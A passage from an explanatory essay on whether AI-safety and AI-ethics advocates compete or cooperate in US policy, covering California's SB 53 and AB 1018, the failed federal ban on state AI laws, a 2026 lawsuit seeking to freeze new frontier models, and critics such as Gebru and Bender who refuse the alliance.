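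Successive drafts that identify who requested each change could prove displacement, but in this case businesses requested the changes.

Business groups weakened SB 53 too. To address opponents' concerns, Wiener dropped its independent audit requirement and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Both bills lost protections in the same session, and a common opponent explains this better than a bargain between the two camps.

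AB 1018 drew much more opposition. More than 80 organizations registered against it, including hospitals, banks, insurers and the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state courts. The council feared that courts would lose their tools for assessing defendants before trial, and estimated the cost at up to $300 million a year. The University of California supported SB 53 but opposed AB 1018, which it expected to cost its health system $42 million initially.

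Samantha Gordon of TechEquity told CalMatters (2025) that she had never seen so many lobbyists try to kill an AI bill as in that final week. Bloomberg Law's *California AI Anti-Discrimination Bill Derailed by Tech Industry* (2025) also attributes the delay partly to the technology industry. The opposition continued even after late amendments exempted generative AI models.

The bill's history before and after these two sessions is also evidence against a trade. A very similar proposal died in an Assembly committee without competition from SB 1047 in 2023, the year before Wiener introduced that bill. AB 1018 returned in August 2026 in a much narrower form, according to the Orange County Business Council's *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026). It missed the Senate's deadline and died, as the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* records.

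Raji blamed corporate influence for the 2025 delay, but she also told CalMatters it was "disappointing" that AB 1018 wasn't a priority for "AI policy folks". The two complaints are compatible, because a dozen safety groups probably couldn't have outweighed 80 opponents, many of them large employers, but their help might at least have saved the audits. Some of those groups had just helped persuade both houses that AI needed rules. There is no evidence that a safety group asked anyone to drop AB 1018, so the case for displacement in California depends on the groups' inaction.

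### The fight over state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models and automated decision systems. The clause threatened Colorado's discrimination law as well as any state law on frontier models, so both camps had reason to oppose it.

The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a large coalition of civil rights organizations, opposed the ban, as did unions and consumer groups. On the safety side, Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed it. Forty state attorneys general from both parties and 17 Republican governors objected too. The US Chamber of Commerce, Andreessen Horowitz and much of the technology industry supported the ban. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the push for it in the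 Senate.

On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. That margin overstates the opposition, because Cruz voted for removal once the ban had clearly lost. A compromise between Cruz and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had collapsed the day before. It would have shortened the ban to five years and made exceptions for laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness, but not for laws on discrimination or catastrophic risk.

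The two camps could therefore work for the same result, but each was defending laws it already wanted, and neither had to give up anything for the other. An offer to protect one kind of law by giving up the other would be a harder test of the alliance.

Later attempts came somewhat closer to that. Republican leaders failed to add a similar ban to the annual defense bill in late 2025, and Trump then issued his December order against state AI laws. A draft leaked in November had attacked both California's frontier law and Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, but the final order named only Colorado's. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that make models alter "truthful outputs", a description aimed at discrimination rules. Commerce also had to look for laws that unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose information, which could include frontier laws like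 California's.

A federal frontier law that overrode the states' other AI rules would be the clearest case of the safety side gaining while the critics lose. Technology companies want a single national rule, and some safety advocates might accept one in exchange for binding federal limits on frontier models. The sponsors of the three main frontier proposals in Congress have not offered that trade so far, since all three would leave stronger state laws in place. But none has passed, and the pressure to make the trade will be greatest when a bill is a few votes short.

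### Common ground in 2026

In 2026, some groups that had worked mainly on present harms publicly accepted part of the safety side's case. One was Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that has long campaigned against the use of AI for surveillance and war. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (September 14, 2026), the group's director, Evan Greer, says that AI companies can't regulate themselves but that people should believe them when they call their technology dangerous. She wants strict rules, written with advice from independent experts and the communities most affected, that hold companies accountable for harm they have already done and prevent future harm.

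Greer did not accept the whole safety agenda. She asked lawmakers not to undermine open-source models, which anyone can download and modify, and not to entrench the largest companies. Many on the safety side worry about open release because nobody can recall a dangerous model afterward. Despite that disagreement, the two camps might be able to campaign together for liability rules, but probably not for licensing.

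Public Citizen went further on November 12, when it joined the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, and two other nonprofits in suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI. They asked a San Francisco court to stop the companies from developing or releasing new models, as Swenson reported in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The plaintiffs are suing under California's unfair competition law. They say the companies are endangering public health and interfering with people's use of their property, including their computers. They also warn of a permanent loss of human control.

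Filing a lawsuit together takes much more commitment than signing a letter. Public Citizen had helped organize the 2023 civil rights briefing and supported AB 1018, so it did not come from the safety side. But the lawsuit mostly pursues the safety side's concerns. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) mentions bioweapons and cyberattacks, and Swenson's account of the complaint doesn't mention discrimination or wrongful denial of benefits. Even if the court froze new models, employers could keep using the hiring software they already have.

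The plaintiffs also say that the companies' models forced them to divert resources from other planned work. Taken at face value, this is an admission of displacement within the groups that formed the alliance, but the plaintiffs also had a strong legal reason to describe their work this way. To sue under the unfair competition law, a plaintiff must have lost money or property, and California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organization can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to counter a threat to its mission. Swenson does not report which projects the plaintiffs postponed, so it isn't clear whether work on present harms suffered.

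The Leadership Conference's own AI agenda hardly changed. In September 2026 the coalition published a collection of essays by Akinwumi and colleagues on jobs, disability, data centers near people's homes, surveillance by immigration authorities, Latino civil rights, state law and voting. None of the essays is about catastrophic risk. Hewitt, who had spoken at the 2023 briefing, wrote the one on why state law is critical to holding technology companies accountable. The contributors were giving their own opinions, but the choice of subjects suggests that the alarm of that month had not redirected the country's best-known civil rights coalition.

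The Leadership Conference is also better equipped to argue its case than when Raji called her side less coordinated. The center that published the essays opened in September 2023, the month of the briefing, as a permanent hub for civil rights advocacy on technology.

### Critics who refuse the alliance

Some of the best-known ethics critics have rejected an alliance with the catastrophic-risk camp from the start. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their coauthors on a well-known paper about the dangers of language models responded to the Future of Life Institute's letter asking for a pause. They agreed with some of its recommendations, such as labeling synthetic media, but wrote that the letter's fearmongering and hype overshadowed them. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency and on companies' exploitation of workers and data.

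They objected more to the letter's premise than to its proposals. In *The AI Con* (2025), Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise an AI utopia and people who fear an AI apocalypse are fundamentally alike, because both exaggerate what the technology can do. On this view, an alliance with those who fear an apocalypse would help companies sell their products even if it won a useful law. The Hugging Face breach of 2026 has weakened the charge of exaggeration.

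Gebru's complaint in October 2026, that companies were capturing their own regulation, is a different reason for refusing. It applies to the voluntary standards the companies signed with Trump, but not to a lawsuit that asks a court to stop those companies from building new models. Bender and Hanna's argument would apply to the lawsuit too, because the plaintiffs rely partly on executives' own warnings that AI could destroy humanity. Anyone who regards those warnings as advertising would think the lawsuit repeats that advertising.
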